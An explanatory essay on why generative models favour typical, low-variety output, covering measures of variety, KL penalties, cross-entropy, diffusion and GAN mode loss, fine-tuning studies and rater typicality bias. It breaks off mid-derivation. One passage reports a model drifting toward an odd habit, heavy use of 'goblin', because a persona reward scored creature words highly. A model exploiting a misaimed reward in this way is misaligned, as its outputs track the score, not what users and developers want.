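# Why generative systems favour the typical, in language models and in other optimised generators

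## What it means for a generator to favour the typical

Generative models are programs that learn from a large collection of examples, such as web pages or captioned pictures, and then produce new items of the same kind. Many of those in daily use answer a request with something conventional, and give nearly the same answer when the request is repeated. Researchers call the severe form "mode collapse", where a generator returns a few outputs although many were possible, but they disagree about the cause.

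In *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave a chat model the request "Tell me a joke about coffee" five times. Each time it told the same joke, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. When they instead asked for five jokes with a probability for each, the model gave five different ones, including one about a latte in therapy. The model could therefore produce other jokes, but it didn't when simply asked for one.

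Image generators tend to produce pictures with a similar look. *The rise of opinionated models* (2025), a blog post, describes this look as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur, and finds it in the products of Midjourney, Google and OpenAI. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where a generator prompted for minimalism returned an oily, over-rendered picture. Some developers acknowledge this similarity. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, Millon and colleagues), which describes an image model from the company Krea, states that many systems have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics.

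Tuning improves the default output that each user sees, but the loss of variety is visible only across a large collection, not in one joke or portrait. *Generative AI mode collapse*, an overview on the essayist Gwern's website, offers this as a reason why the problem persists.

### Where the pressure can enter

Developers build a generator in stages, and a push towards the typical could come from any of them.

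Training begins with a base model, which learns only to imitate a large body of data. A base language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text, and training raises the probability of the token that did. Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from corrupted pictures and can then gradually turn pure noise into a clean image. A perfect imitator would be exactly as varied and as lopsided as its data. If the mugging joke made up a third of the coffee jokes on the web, it would make up a third of the model's. Real models imitate imperfectly, and their errors may be biased in one direction.

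Post-training is all the training that follows. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which is more imitation, but of a smaller set of chosen examples. It often includes preference tuning, which moves the generator towards outputs that people like better. People cannot judge millions of outputs by hand, so developers collect human comparisons or ratings and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs roughly as those people would. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the generator so that its outputs score higher. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can use a verifiable reward instead of human judgments.

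The model that Lee and colleagues describe went through most of this. It learned from billions of images, then from a small hand-picked set of highly aesthetic ones, then from pairs of better and worse images. Reinforcement learning came last, with separate rewards for general aesthetics, fidelity to the prompt, legible text and the absence of faults such as extra fingers.

A generator that only chases a reward can drift a long way from sensible output. Developers therefore often tie it to a reference model, the model from which reward training started. The tie is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, draw an output from the tuned model, divide its probability under the tuned model by its probability under the reference model, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. The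 result is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model)

where the coefficient β sets the price of moving away. A large β keeps the generator near the reference model, and a small one lets the reward dominate. The order of the two models matters here. The penalty is heavy when the tuned model often produces things that the reference model almost never would. It is much lighter when the tuned model merely stops producing some of what the reference model would: a model that drops half of the reference model's probability and keeps the rest in proportion pays β times the logarithm of 2, about 0.69β. So a KL penalty limits the loss of variety without forbidding it.

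Sampling is the last stage, in which a rule turns a trained language model's probabilities into an output. The usual control is temperature, which at low values favours the tokens that were already probable. Image generators commonly use guidance, which pushes each image to fit its prompt more strongly. Both settings change the output without changing the model.

### Four things that "average" can mean

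People who dislike AI output often call it average. The word has at least four meanings here, and a generator can be average in one sense but not in the others.

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the items divided by their number, so it can be calculated for pixels but not for jokes about coffee. Averaging a thousand portraits pixel by pixel gives a soft blur of a face that resembles none of them. The glossy look is therefore not the mean of the training pictures, since people complain that the images are too shiny and too bright rather than blurred.

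The mode is the single most probable item. A joke with a probability of 3 percent is the mode if every other joke is less probable. For long outputs, the mode can be very odd. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable sequence of a hundred tosses is all heads, yet almost every real run has around forty tails. The most probable story might likewise be unlike any story a reader would call normal.

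A prototype is the item that people find most representative of its kind. Many English speakers would name a robin before a chicken as an example of a bird, though chickens are far more numerous. The glossy portrait may also be a prototype. Most photographs of people lack flawless skin and studio light, but a common idea of a good portrait includes both. *Position* (2025), a paper on aesthetic tuning, reports that image generators produce conventionally beautiful pictures even when explicitly instructed otherwise, and that historically significant artworks score far below AI-generated images. Viewers may not share that taste, since human evaluators in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) preferred the researchers' own photorealistic images to the stylised "AI look".

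The remaining meaning, low variety, applies only to a set of outputs. Narrowing is the loss of variety among outputs for the same prompt, whichever outputs remain. Typical output is close to what is most common or most conventional in the data the generator learned from. This includes the mode of a short answer and often the prototype.

### Narrow without being typical

The coffee joke is a stock pun that came back every time, so it seems to be common both in human writing and in generated text. Examples like it make the two easy to confuse, but they differ in generated stories. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, gave four models bare requests such as "Write a story" and collected 20,000 results. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2 percent of them and the name Elias in 26.5 percent, and 88.3 percent contained at least one of eleven words. "Elias" occurs 2,428 times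 per million words in the generated stories, about 900 times its rate of 2.7 per million in a collection of 2,700 English novels from 2007 to 2021.

The name Elias is not common in the training data either, at least for OLMo 3, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI has published. It occurs 4.0 times per million words in the fiction among the model's web pages and 52.7 times per million in the stories among its post-training data. The second figure is well above the rate in novels, so the overuse may have begun in post-training. But the rate in the generated stories is about 46 times as high as that second figure.

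Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found much the same pattern in names across 20 models and four languages. They compared the five most frequent names in generated stories with the five most popular in civil registers. The lists shared no names in English, Spanish or German. In French they shared Leo, the name of 16.6 percent of the generated characters and 0.7 percent of real babies.

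The same researchers also gave each model a list of its 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. Most models then repeated names less often and used more invented ones. Llama 3.3 70B, which had seldom named its characters before, now repeated bizarre names, using Zorvath 78 times and Zephyrine 73 times. The chance that two of its characters shared a name rose from 2.8 to 8.1 percent, though the size of the rise is uncertain because the lower figure is based on only about thirty named characters.

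A badly aimed reward can have a similar effect. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT‑5.1. The company traced this unconventional habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, which tended to give higher scores to answers that contained creature words.

A generator can also give common answers most of the time without losing any variety, as a base model would if it imitated its data perfectly.

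### Measuring variety

Suppose a generator answers the same prompt twice, independently. The chance that the two answers match is the collision probability. Both answers are answer *i* with probability pᵢ × pᵢ, so the total is the sum of the squared probabilities:

C = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

The inverse of the collision probability, 1/C, is the effective number of answers. Ten equally likely answers give a collision probability of 0.1 and an effective number of ten. If one of the ten has most of the probability, the effective number falls towards one.

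Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The collision probability is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, which makes about 2.6 effective answers. Raising each probability to the power 3 and rescaling so that they add up to one widens every lead. A goes from two and a half times as probable as C to more than fifteen times as probable. A low sampling temperature does this to a single choice, and *Verbalized Sampling* derives a power of the same kind from the preferences of human raters. The last row below reverses the cubed probabilities, so that C, originally the least probable answer, dominates.

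| Generator | A | B | C | Collision probability | Effective answers | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Cubed | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 0.18 |
| Cubed and reversed | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 0.85 |

The two altered generators are equally narrow, but only the cubed one favours the typical answer. They have the same collision probability, because that measure depends on the sizes of the shares and not on which answer holds each one. Their KL divergences differ. For the same amount of narrowing, a KL penalty is more than four times as large when the narrowing favours the rare answer, so Elias and the goblins need more explanation than the coffee joke.

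Long texts almost never match word for word, so researchers often compare their embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. The mean pairwise similarity is the average cosine similarity over every pair of answers to a prompt.

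Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, used this measure on 23 openly available language models and 390 prompts in 13 languages, with 50 answers per model and prompt. Answers from the same model had a mean similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.657 for answers from different people to the same prompts. Comparing one model with several people puts the model at a disadvantage, but answers from different models were also more similar than the human answers, at 0.750.

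The same study exposed a weakness in the measure. The smallest models scored as very diverse in Japanese and Basque, but when Davey and colleagues read the output, they found incoherent strings of characters. These scored as diverse because they had little resemblance to one another. A high diversity score is therefore desirable only if the outputs are also acceptable answers.

### Variety compared with what?

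A collision probability of 1 is correct for "What is the capital of France?" and badly wrong for "Toss a fair coin", where the right value is 0.5. A collision probability can therefore be judged only against a stated target. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) test fine-tuned models by dividing the model's collision probability by that of the target population. This collision ratio is above 1 when the model is narrower than the target and below 1 when it is more scattered, a fault they call over-dispersion. In the three-answer example, with the original generator as the target, the cubed generator has a ratio of 0.64/0.38, or about 1.7.

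Random choices have an obvious target distribution, and models can miss it by a wide margin. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when every option should be equally likely, more than 94 percent of calls return the same one. For a coin, a 94 percent share would mean a collision probability of about 0.89, a ratio of nearly 1.8 to the fair coin's 0.5.

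Open-ended requests have no such obvious target, and a poor choice of comparison can make almost any model look collapsed. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study of repetition within and across language models, treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. It used pairs of answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, and their median similarity is about 0.11. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that any two answers to the same question share a topic and a vocabulary. They collected pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 percent of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The objection is valid but does not refute the finding, because the original study's same-prompt pairs passed the threshold two to three times as often.

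Counting ideas directly avoids the threshold problem. Schaeffer and colleagues gathered 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of them. Rivers are an old and popular comparison for time, so without a matching set of human metaphors, nobody can tell how much of this high concentration comes from the models.

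The right target depends on the question. Researchers should compare a model with its own base model to find out what post-training did to it, and with the people it stands in for if they want simulated survey respondents. A model could pass one of these tests and fail the other.

There are four competing explanations for why generators produce typical and narrow output. The imitation view is that common patterns dominate the training data, and a model that learns the data imperfectly relies on them even more. The rater view is that human judges tend to pick the more familiar of two equally good outputs, which trains the generator to produce familiar ones. The reward view is broader and holds that maximising any score, even one that doesn't favour the familiar, concentrates output on whatever scores highest. The sampling view is that the trained model can still produce varied outputs, but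 settings such as temperature and guidance keep the less probable ones from appearing.

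## The view that imitating training data causes it

Every generator begins by imitating data, so its output could start to narrow before training uses any human ratings or rewards. On this view, a model that learns to predict its data tends towards the average of that data, loses the rare cases first, and ends up as narrow as the last small set of examples it learned from.

### Predicting the average

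The simplest argument concerns squared error, a common measure of how wrong a numerical prediction is. Suppose half of the data are 0 and half are 10, and a model must answer with one number. If it always answers 0, it is right half of the time and off by 10 the other half, so its average squared error is 50. The same is true if it always answers 10. An answer of 5 is always off by 5, so its average squared error is 25, the lowest of any answer. Training on squared error therefore pushes the model towards 5, a value that never occurs in the data.

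In a picture, this averaging happens at every pixel, and the result is blur. If a ball in a video might go left or right, the next-frame prediction with the lowest squared error shows a faint ball in both places. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, trained a network to predict the next frame of a video from the previous four. With squared error, its predictions were blurry, and became blurrier further into the future. On a standard measure of similarity to the true frame, applied where the picture was moving, it scored 27.6, while repeating the last frame scored 28.6. Using absolute error weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, because the best single answer is then the median.

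A model of this kind gives only one answer per input, so its output is as narrow as possible. That answer is an arithmetic average, which may not be typical of the data. For example, the model could answer 5 when the data contain only 0 and 10.

### Losing the rare cases

Models that assign probabilities can also underestimate the probability of rare sentences. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, built an artificial language in which they could calculate it. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language to learn. They then trained new models on a million sentences it generated and tested them on 500,000 others. The new models gave the test sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was larger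 for rarer sentences. More training data reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

After about five passes through the data, one of the models matched the true probabilities of its training sentences almost perfectly, including rare ones, but still underestimated the probabilities of new sentences, so lack of capacity was not the reason for the underestimates.

Any imperfect model must give real sentences less log-probability on average than the true distribution does. LeBrun and colleagues found that the models overestimated ill-formed sentences, which the researchers had made by corrupting good ones. They did not find that the missing probability had gone to the most common sentences. Common sentences lost less probability than rare ones and so became relatively more likely, but the models also produced more nonsense.

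The best evidence for the imitation view comes from fine-tuning models on datasets whose variety is known. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) drew sets of about 200,000 short stories from a synthetic collection, each spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics. They fine-tuned models with 2.5 billion parameters on each set, generated new stories and had another language model label the topics. Models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. Varying the number of personas instead had the same effect. Because all the sets were the same size, the loss of variety came from the range of the training data, not the amount.

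### What cross-entropy rewards

Language models train on cross-entropy, not squared error. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The model can divide its probability among several answers instead of choosing one.

With data that are half 0 and half 10, a model that gives each value a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy of 0.69. One that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a cross-entropy of 1.20. If it gives all its probability to 0, the cross-entropy is infinite, because half of the data had a predicted probability of zero. The lowest value always comes from reproducing the proportions in the data:

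cross-entropy = entropy of the data + KL(data ‖ model)

The entropy of the data is fixed, so training can only reduce the KL divergence, which is zero when the model matches the data exactly. The KL penalty used in reward training takes the two distributions in the opposite order, so a model can drop outputs with little increase in the penalty. Under cross-entropy, the loss is infinite if the model gives zero probability to anything that occurs in the data. Adding nonsense raises the loss much less. If a model gives a tenth of its probability to ill-formed text and is otherwise perfect, its loss rises by only 0.11 nats. This fits what LeBrun and colleagues found about the missing probability.

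The loss function of language models avoids favouring the average or the mode only if the data show the full range of answers, and a fine-tuning set often has just one answer for each prompt. *SED-SFT* (2026) therefore blames cross-entropy itself, arguing that it drives the model to converge quickly on the single given answer. This is correct for a prompt with one answer, since the training loss is lowest when the model gives that answer every time. But if the set had a thousand different answers to the prompt, the same loss would be lowest when the model spread its probability over all of them. The problem is therefore the small sample rather than the loss, unless the loss is expected to make up for the missing answers.

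### Why diffusion models do not produce averages

Diffusion models train on squared error, yet their pictures are sharp and varied. *On Inference Stability for Diffusion Models* (2023) describes how training adds random noise to a picture and the network learns to predict that noise by minimising squared error. This amounts to predicting the clean picture, and the best prediction is the average of all the pictures that could lie under the noise. When the input is pure noise, any picture could lie under it, so the prediction is a blur.

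Generators avoid the blur by removing noise gradually instead of using that prediction as the picture. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) explains that a very noisy sample needs many small denoising steps rather than one. The early steps keep most of the current noisy sample and move it slightly towards the prediction. Later steps rely more on the prediction, and the last step uses only the prediction.

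To see why this works, suppose the current noisy value in the example with 0 and 10 is 7. The best prediction is an average of 0 and 10, weighted by how likely each is to have produced a 7, which depends on the amount of noise.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Probability that the clean value is 10 | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 9.0 |
| 1 | more than 0.99 | 10.0 |

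Under heavy noise, the prediction is close to the overall average of 5, but the generator takes only a small step towards it. As the noise shrinks, the prediction for a run at 7 moves towards 10, and the run ends there. A run at 3 at the same stage ends at 0. The random start and any noise added along the way put about half of the runs on each side, so the finished outputs are about half 0 and half 10, like the data. Each step predicts an average, but over fewer and fewer possibilities. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this process in a picture as refining coarse structures into fine details.

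The same network can still produce averages if someone runs it differently. *On the Asymptotic Mean Square Error Optimality of Diffusion Models* (2024) uses a diffusion model to clean up noisy signals, a task for which an average is useful. Its method passes on only the predicted mean at each step and adds no fresh random noise, which keeps the result close to the average of all clean signals that fit the noisy one. Training with squared error therefore doesn't determine whether a generator produces averages. The blur argument fails for ordinary diffusion sampling, although an imperfectly trained diffusion model could still lose variety in other ways.

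### Missing modes in adversarial networks

Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, can leave out much of the data they are trained to imitate. A GAN consists of two networks. The discriminator learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce pictures that the discriminator classifies as real.

Mathieu and colleagues added a discriminator to their video network because a discriminator can easily recognise an averaged frame as fake. It would accept a sharp frame with the ball on the left or one with the ball on the right, but nothing requires the generator to produce both. The researchers trained their network with and without random noise as an extra input, saw no difference, and reported the results without it. Without noise, the network predicted only one future for each clip, so adversarial training reduced the blur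 but did not restore the variety.

The problem also affects GANs that do use random noise. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) proved that training can appear successful while the generator's distribution is far from the target. A discriminator of limited size can detect only some differences between distributions, and a generator with relatively few distinct outputs can go undetected by every discriminator of that size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version of this result and notes that it leaves open whether the generator covers all modes of the data.

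In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) used the birthday paradox to test whether this happens in practice. Among 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is about even, although there are 365 days. They used the same reasoning to estimate how many different pictures a generator can make. If random batches of 400 pictures contain a duplicate half of the time, the effective number of pictures is only about 115,000. They found that well-known GANs had learned distributions with fairly few distinct outputs.

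Whether imitation causes narrowing depends on how a developer scores the imitation. Cross-entropy loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to a mode in the training data, while a GAN's discriminator may not detect that a mode is missing.

### Errors in either direction

Cross-entropy leads to the right distribution if the data are unlimited, but real models learn from finite samples. Skobelev and colleagues worked out what this does to variety. They imagine training the same model many times, each time on a new sample from the same target population. The collision gap is the model's collision probability minus the target's, so it is positive when the model is too narrow. Averaged over the training runs, it has three parts:

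expected collision gap = variance + squared bias + alignment

Variance measures how much the model's probabilities differ from run to run, summed over all answers. It narrows output even when the errors average to zero across runs. Suppose a model of a fair coin gives heads a probability of 0.4 in half the runs and 0.6 in the other half. The average is correct, but each run has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50.

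The bias of an answer is its average probability over the runs minus its true probability. Squared bias is the sum of the squares of these biases, so it can't be negative either. Alignment is twice the sum of each answer's bias times its true probability. It is positive when the biases favour answers that were already common, and negative when they favour rare ones.

The three-answer example from the first section, with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, shows how the parts combine. The table leaves out variance by assuming every run produces the same model, and its figures are rounded.

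| Model | Probabilities | Squared bias | Alignment | Collision gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers equal | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.05 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Cubed | 0.78, 0.17, 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Cubed and reversed | 0.05, 0.17, 0.78 | 0.56 | −0.30 | 0.26 |

Only the alignment term distinguishes typical output from output that is merely narrow. It is positive for the cubed model and negative for the reversed one. The model that treats all answers equally is too varied, as models that have learned very little often are.

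Skobelev and colleagues also proved a limit on the size of the gap:

|collision gap| ≤ √KL(target ‖ model)

A model that accurately imitates its training data cannot severely narrow its range of answers. The collision probability is an average over pairs of answers, counting 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and any such average must be similar for two distributions that are close to each other. Pinsker's inequality limits how much the averages can differ for a given KL divergence, which is the quantity that cross-entropy training reduces. If a model's cross-entropy is within 0.01 of the lowest possible value, its collision probability is within 0.1 of the target's.

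The limit is useful for one-word answers but almost useless for long texts such as stories, because the divergence adds up over the tokens. At 0.01 per token, the total reaches 1 after a hundred tokens, and the formula then allows a gap of any size.

#### Artificial languages

The researchers tested the decomposition on two artificial languages in which they knew every probability. For each language, they trained 100 small models at each of 100 sample sizes.

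The models of the first language started from random settings, with their probabilities widely spread. They remained too varied with the smallest samples but were too narrow at most sample sizes. The narrowing came from the variance and the squared bias. It did not come from a preference for common tokens, because alignment was negative throughout.

For the second language, the researchers first trained the models to concentrate on 32 common tokens and then fine-tuned them on the full language. The models' average collision ratio was about 5.2 before fine-tuning and still about 4.5 after fine-tuning on 500 sequences. Alignment was positive only at intermediate sample sizes, and even then it accounted for at most 31 percent of the excess. Small samples usually caused narrowing in these experiments, as the imitation view predicts, but mostly not by pulling the models towards the typical.

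#### Surveys and computer programs

The next test used real people's answers to three large opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt described a person by traits such as age, sex, region and education, and asked for one of the listed answers. The test covered four small chat models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Alibaba's Qwen.

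Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median collision ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, so they gave roughly a third to two-thirds as many effective answers as people did. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the survey answers with ordinary cross-entropy. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10 percent of the human level on every survey. The median share of probability on the wrong options also fell, from between 32 and 76 percent before fine-tuning to between 6 and 11 percent with the full data.

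The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, started close to the human level, with ratios of 0.99 to 1.10, and small fine-tuning sets made it worse. On the General Social Survey, its ratio rose to 2.22, meaning it had lost more than half of its effective answers, before more data brought it back down. A developer with only a few hundred examples might end up with a worse model than the original.

The survey result has two other limits. The researchers held back some respondents for testing but no questions, so it is unclear whether the variety would carry over to new questions. All four models had also been through post-training before the experiment. Fine-tuning on human answers removed their narrowness, but this does not show which earlier step had caused it.

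The last test used CodeNet, a collection of people's solutions to programming problems. Complete programs almost never match exactly, so Skobelev and colleagues counted how many changes would turn one program's structure into another's. Before fine-tuning, both Qwen models were more varied than the human programmers, with ratios of 0.74 and 0.84, and both Gemma models were less varied, with ratios of 1.04 and 1.64. On the same problems, fine-tuning moved the Qwen ratios to 0.92 and 1.00, respectively, and both Gemma ratios to 0.97.

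The comparison counts only programs that Python can parse. Only 13.5 percent of one Qwen model's output parsed before fine-tuning, compared with 89.7 percent afterwards, so its early score is based on a small and perhaps unusual part of what it wrote. The change in the less varied Gemma model is firmer evidence, since more than 90 percent of its programs parsed both before and after.

### Fine-tuning that still narrows

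Other work from 2026 finds that supervised fine-tuning reduces variety. Springer and colleagues trained language models from scratch in three sizes and fine-tuned them on a standard set of instructions and answers. They then asked the models for stories and scored how much these varied in features such as setting, genre and main character. In the largest model, fine-tuning lowered the score from 8.56 to 6.88. Output became less varied as the fine-tuning set grew, and the models that fitted the set best produced the least varied output.

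This result is consistent with that of Skobelev and colleagues, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two studies used different fine-tuning targets and measured different distances. More data brings a model closer to whatever the data contain. Survey answers from thousands of people contain a wide range of opinions, while a set of example answers for a chat assistant may contain a narrow range of stories. Accurate imitation reduces the distance from the fine-tuning target, which Skobelev and colleagues measured, but can increase the distance from the base model, which Springer and colleagues measured.

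Springer and colleagues therefore blame the data, and the results of their remedy support this explanation. During initial training, they placed short labels before each passage, such as its topic, location and characters. During fine-tuning, the model learned to write answers that fitted the labels but did not train on the labels themselves, so it kept the wide range of labels it had learned earlier. In use, it generates labels first and then an answer to match. The largest model's variety score rose to 8.30, closing about 85 percent of the gap to the base model, while its scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. Fine-tuning still used cross-entropy on the answers, and the method only stopped the model from copying the fine-tuning set's choice of subjects.

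They also found that larger released models lose more variety in post-training than smaller ones. But released chat models have often had reward training as well as supervised training, and *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that the two affect different kinds of diversity. The models that Springer and colleagues trained themselves are therefore better evidence about the effect of imitation.

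Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute more of the effect to the loss. They fine-tuned six models on Alpaca, a widely used set of instructions with example answers, and measured how many words and phrases different answers to the same prompt shared, on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher means more repetition. When continuing short stories, five of the six models scored between 9 and 14 before fine-tuning and between 22 and 25 after it. The sixth, Qwen-3-8B, fell slightly from 24.9 to 22.3, which the researchers attribute to its earlier post-training. All six became more repetitive on short instructions. A language model that graded the answers rated their quality higher after fine-tuning.

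Klypa and Cherednichenko name two causes. A model that trains on a small set learns the dominant patterns and neglects the rare ones, and it forgets some of what it learned before. They propose a modified loss called TOFU, which gives more weight to tokens that the model underestimates and keeps its probabilities from becoming too extreme. TOFU brought repetition in the stories back to between 11 and 13, though quality was slightly lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

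A better result with a different loss does not prove that cross-entropy is biased. TOFU builds on GEM, a loss from *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), which also found that cross-entropy fine-tuning narrows a model. Klypa and Cherednichenko show that GEM amounts to fitting a sharpened version of the model's probabilities to the data. If the sharpened version matched the data perfectly, the model itself would be more varied than the data. Such a loss can counteract a narrow or small training set, but it does so by imitating the data less accurately. The comparison was also with the base models, not with the answers in Alpaca, so it does not show whether the fine-tuned models were narrower than the data they were fine-tuned on.

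Small errors of imitation may matter more in long texts. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the token probabilities of 14 language models. They found that the models put too much probability on a few of the acceptable tokens and do not reliably rank acceptable tokens above unacceptable ones. In one test, a Qwen model continued a story that began with the word "In". The token ranked 201st, "Obsidian", led to a story about Obsidian City that an automatic judge gave full marks. The token ranked 208th produced "Ineeded to write a story, so I did", but the token ranked 10,002nd led to a story that also received full marks. LeBrun and colleagues found a similar pattern in much smaller models, which gave too little probability to good but rare text and too much to bad text.

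The losses multiply as a text gets longer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that if token probabilities fall steeply with rank, and nearly all output has to be acceptable, then the share of acceptable texts that a model effectively uses at least halves with each real choice. After ten such choices, that share is at most about a thousandth. The proof assumes a simplified shape for the probabilities, but it shows how a modest fault at each token could severely narrow the range of whole stories. Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not blame the loss function, the data or small samples for the faults, and they leave open which stage of training causes them.

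Correcting single tokens does not reliably solve the problem either. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning that teaches models to match stated probabilities. The training widened their choice of first token, but the benefit for open-ended answers was uneven. GPT-OSS-20B gave more distinct answers, but they were less useful.

Narrow data can explain why a fine-tuned model is narrower than its base model, but not why its output would be narrower than the data. The name Elias seems to be an example of the latter, since it is far more common in generated stories than even in the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data. Part of the excess may come from the prompt, because a bare "Write a story" could draw on a narrower set of examples than the full set of stories in the data. Small-sample variance could also add to it. But accurate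 imitation of plentiful data would not by itself amplify the name.

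## The view that human raters reward the familiar

A rater who compares two equally good answers still has to choose one. On this view, raters usually choose the more familiar answer, and preference tuning then trains the generator to favour familiar answers too.

*Verbalized Sampling*, which came out in October 2025 and later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, makes the most detailed case for this view. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed the training methods, such as the use of a single reward model for people with different tastes. In this paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that output would narrow even if the reward model and the optimisation worked perfectly, because the human comparisons are themselves biased. They attribute this to typicality bias, a rater's tendency to prefer the more conventional of two equally good outputs. Skobelev and colleagues point out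 that collecting more comparisons would not help, because a larger sample of biased judgments has the same bias.

### Familiarity and novelty in psychology

Zhang and colleagues base their hypothesis on several older findings in psychology. The best known is the mere-exposure effect. Robert Zajonc reported in 1968 that people guessed more favourable meanings for nonsense words and Chinese-like characters they had seen more often, and that they also liked photographs of strangers more after seeing them more often. People also tend to judge text as truer and better when it is easy to process, a quality called processing fluency. They examine information less critically when it fits what they already believe.

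Research on faces suggests that people find average faces attractive, but not the most attractive. In 1990, Judith Langlois and Lori Roggman blended photographs of up to 32 faces, and raters found the larger blends more attractive than most of the individual faces. In 1994, David Perrett, Karen May and Sakiko Yoshikawa found that raters preferred a blend of the more attractive faces to a blend of all the faces. Exaggerating the difference between the two blends made the preferred one more attractive still.

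People also get bored and look for novelty, especially in creative work. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by language models. Stories that readers rated as more creative also tended to get higher ratings for novelty, originality and surprise. Readers gave slightly higher ratings to stories with lower perplexity, meaning text that a language model can predict more easily, but the strongest correlation was only −0.23. So readers valued surprise in a story while slightly preferring predictable wording.

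Skilled writers do not aim for the most predictable wording. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) describes a gap in uncertainty between models and professional writers, and names typicality bias among models' problems with creative writing.

The rating task itself may favour familiarity more than ordinary reading does. A rater who sees a joke once, next to one alternative, can't get tired of it as a regular user can. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may rely on heuristics or superficial features, and that a forced choice may record a preference where the rater has none. It recommends letting raters answer "unsure", which would also mean fewer ties that raters settle by picking the more typical response.

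### How a small bias sharpens the output

*Verbalized Sampling* expresses the hypothesis as a formula for the reward that an answer receives:

reward = true merit + α × log(base probability)

True merit is the answer's quality apart from its familiarity. The base probability is what the base model assigns to the answer, and it measures how typical the answer is. The number α is the strength of the bias. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so the second term is a deduction, which is larger for less probable answers. The original formula also has a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer and does not affect the result.

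Training maximises the average reward minus the KL penalty, and the reference model in this derivation is the base model. To find the best possible outcome, imagine moving a little probability from one answer to another. At the optimum, no such move can improve the total, so this quantity must be the same for every answer:

reward − β × log(tuned probability / base probability)

If it were higher for one answer than for the others, training could gain by making that answer more probable. Doing so would increase the second term until the difference disappeared. Solving for the tuned probability gives

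tuned probability ∝ base probability × exp(reward / β)

Here exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. The symbol ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to one.

The last step is to insert the biased reward. The exponential of (α/β) × log(base probability) is simply the base probability raised to the power α/β. The formula already contains the base probability once, so the powers add up:

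tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true merit / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

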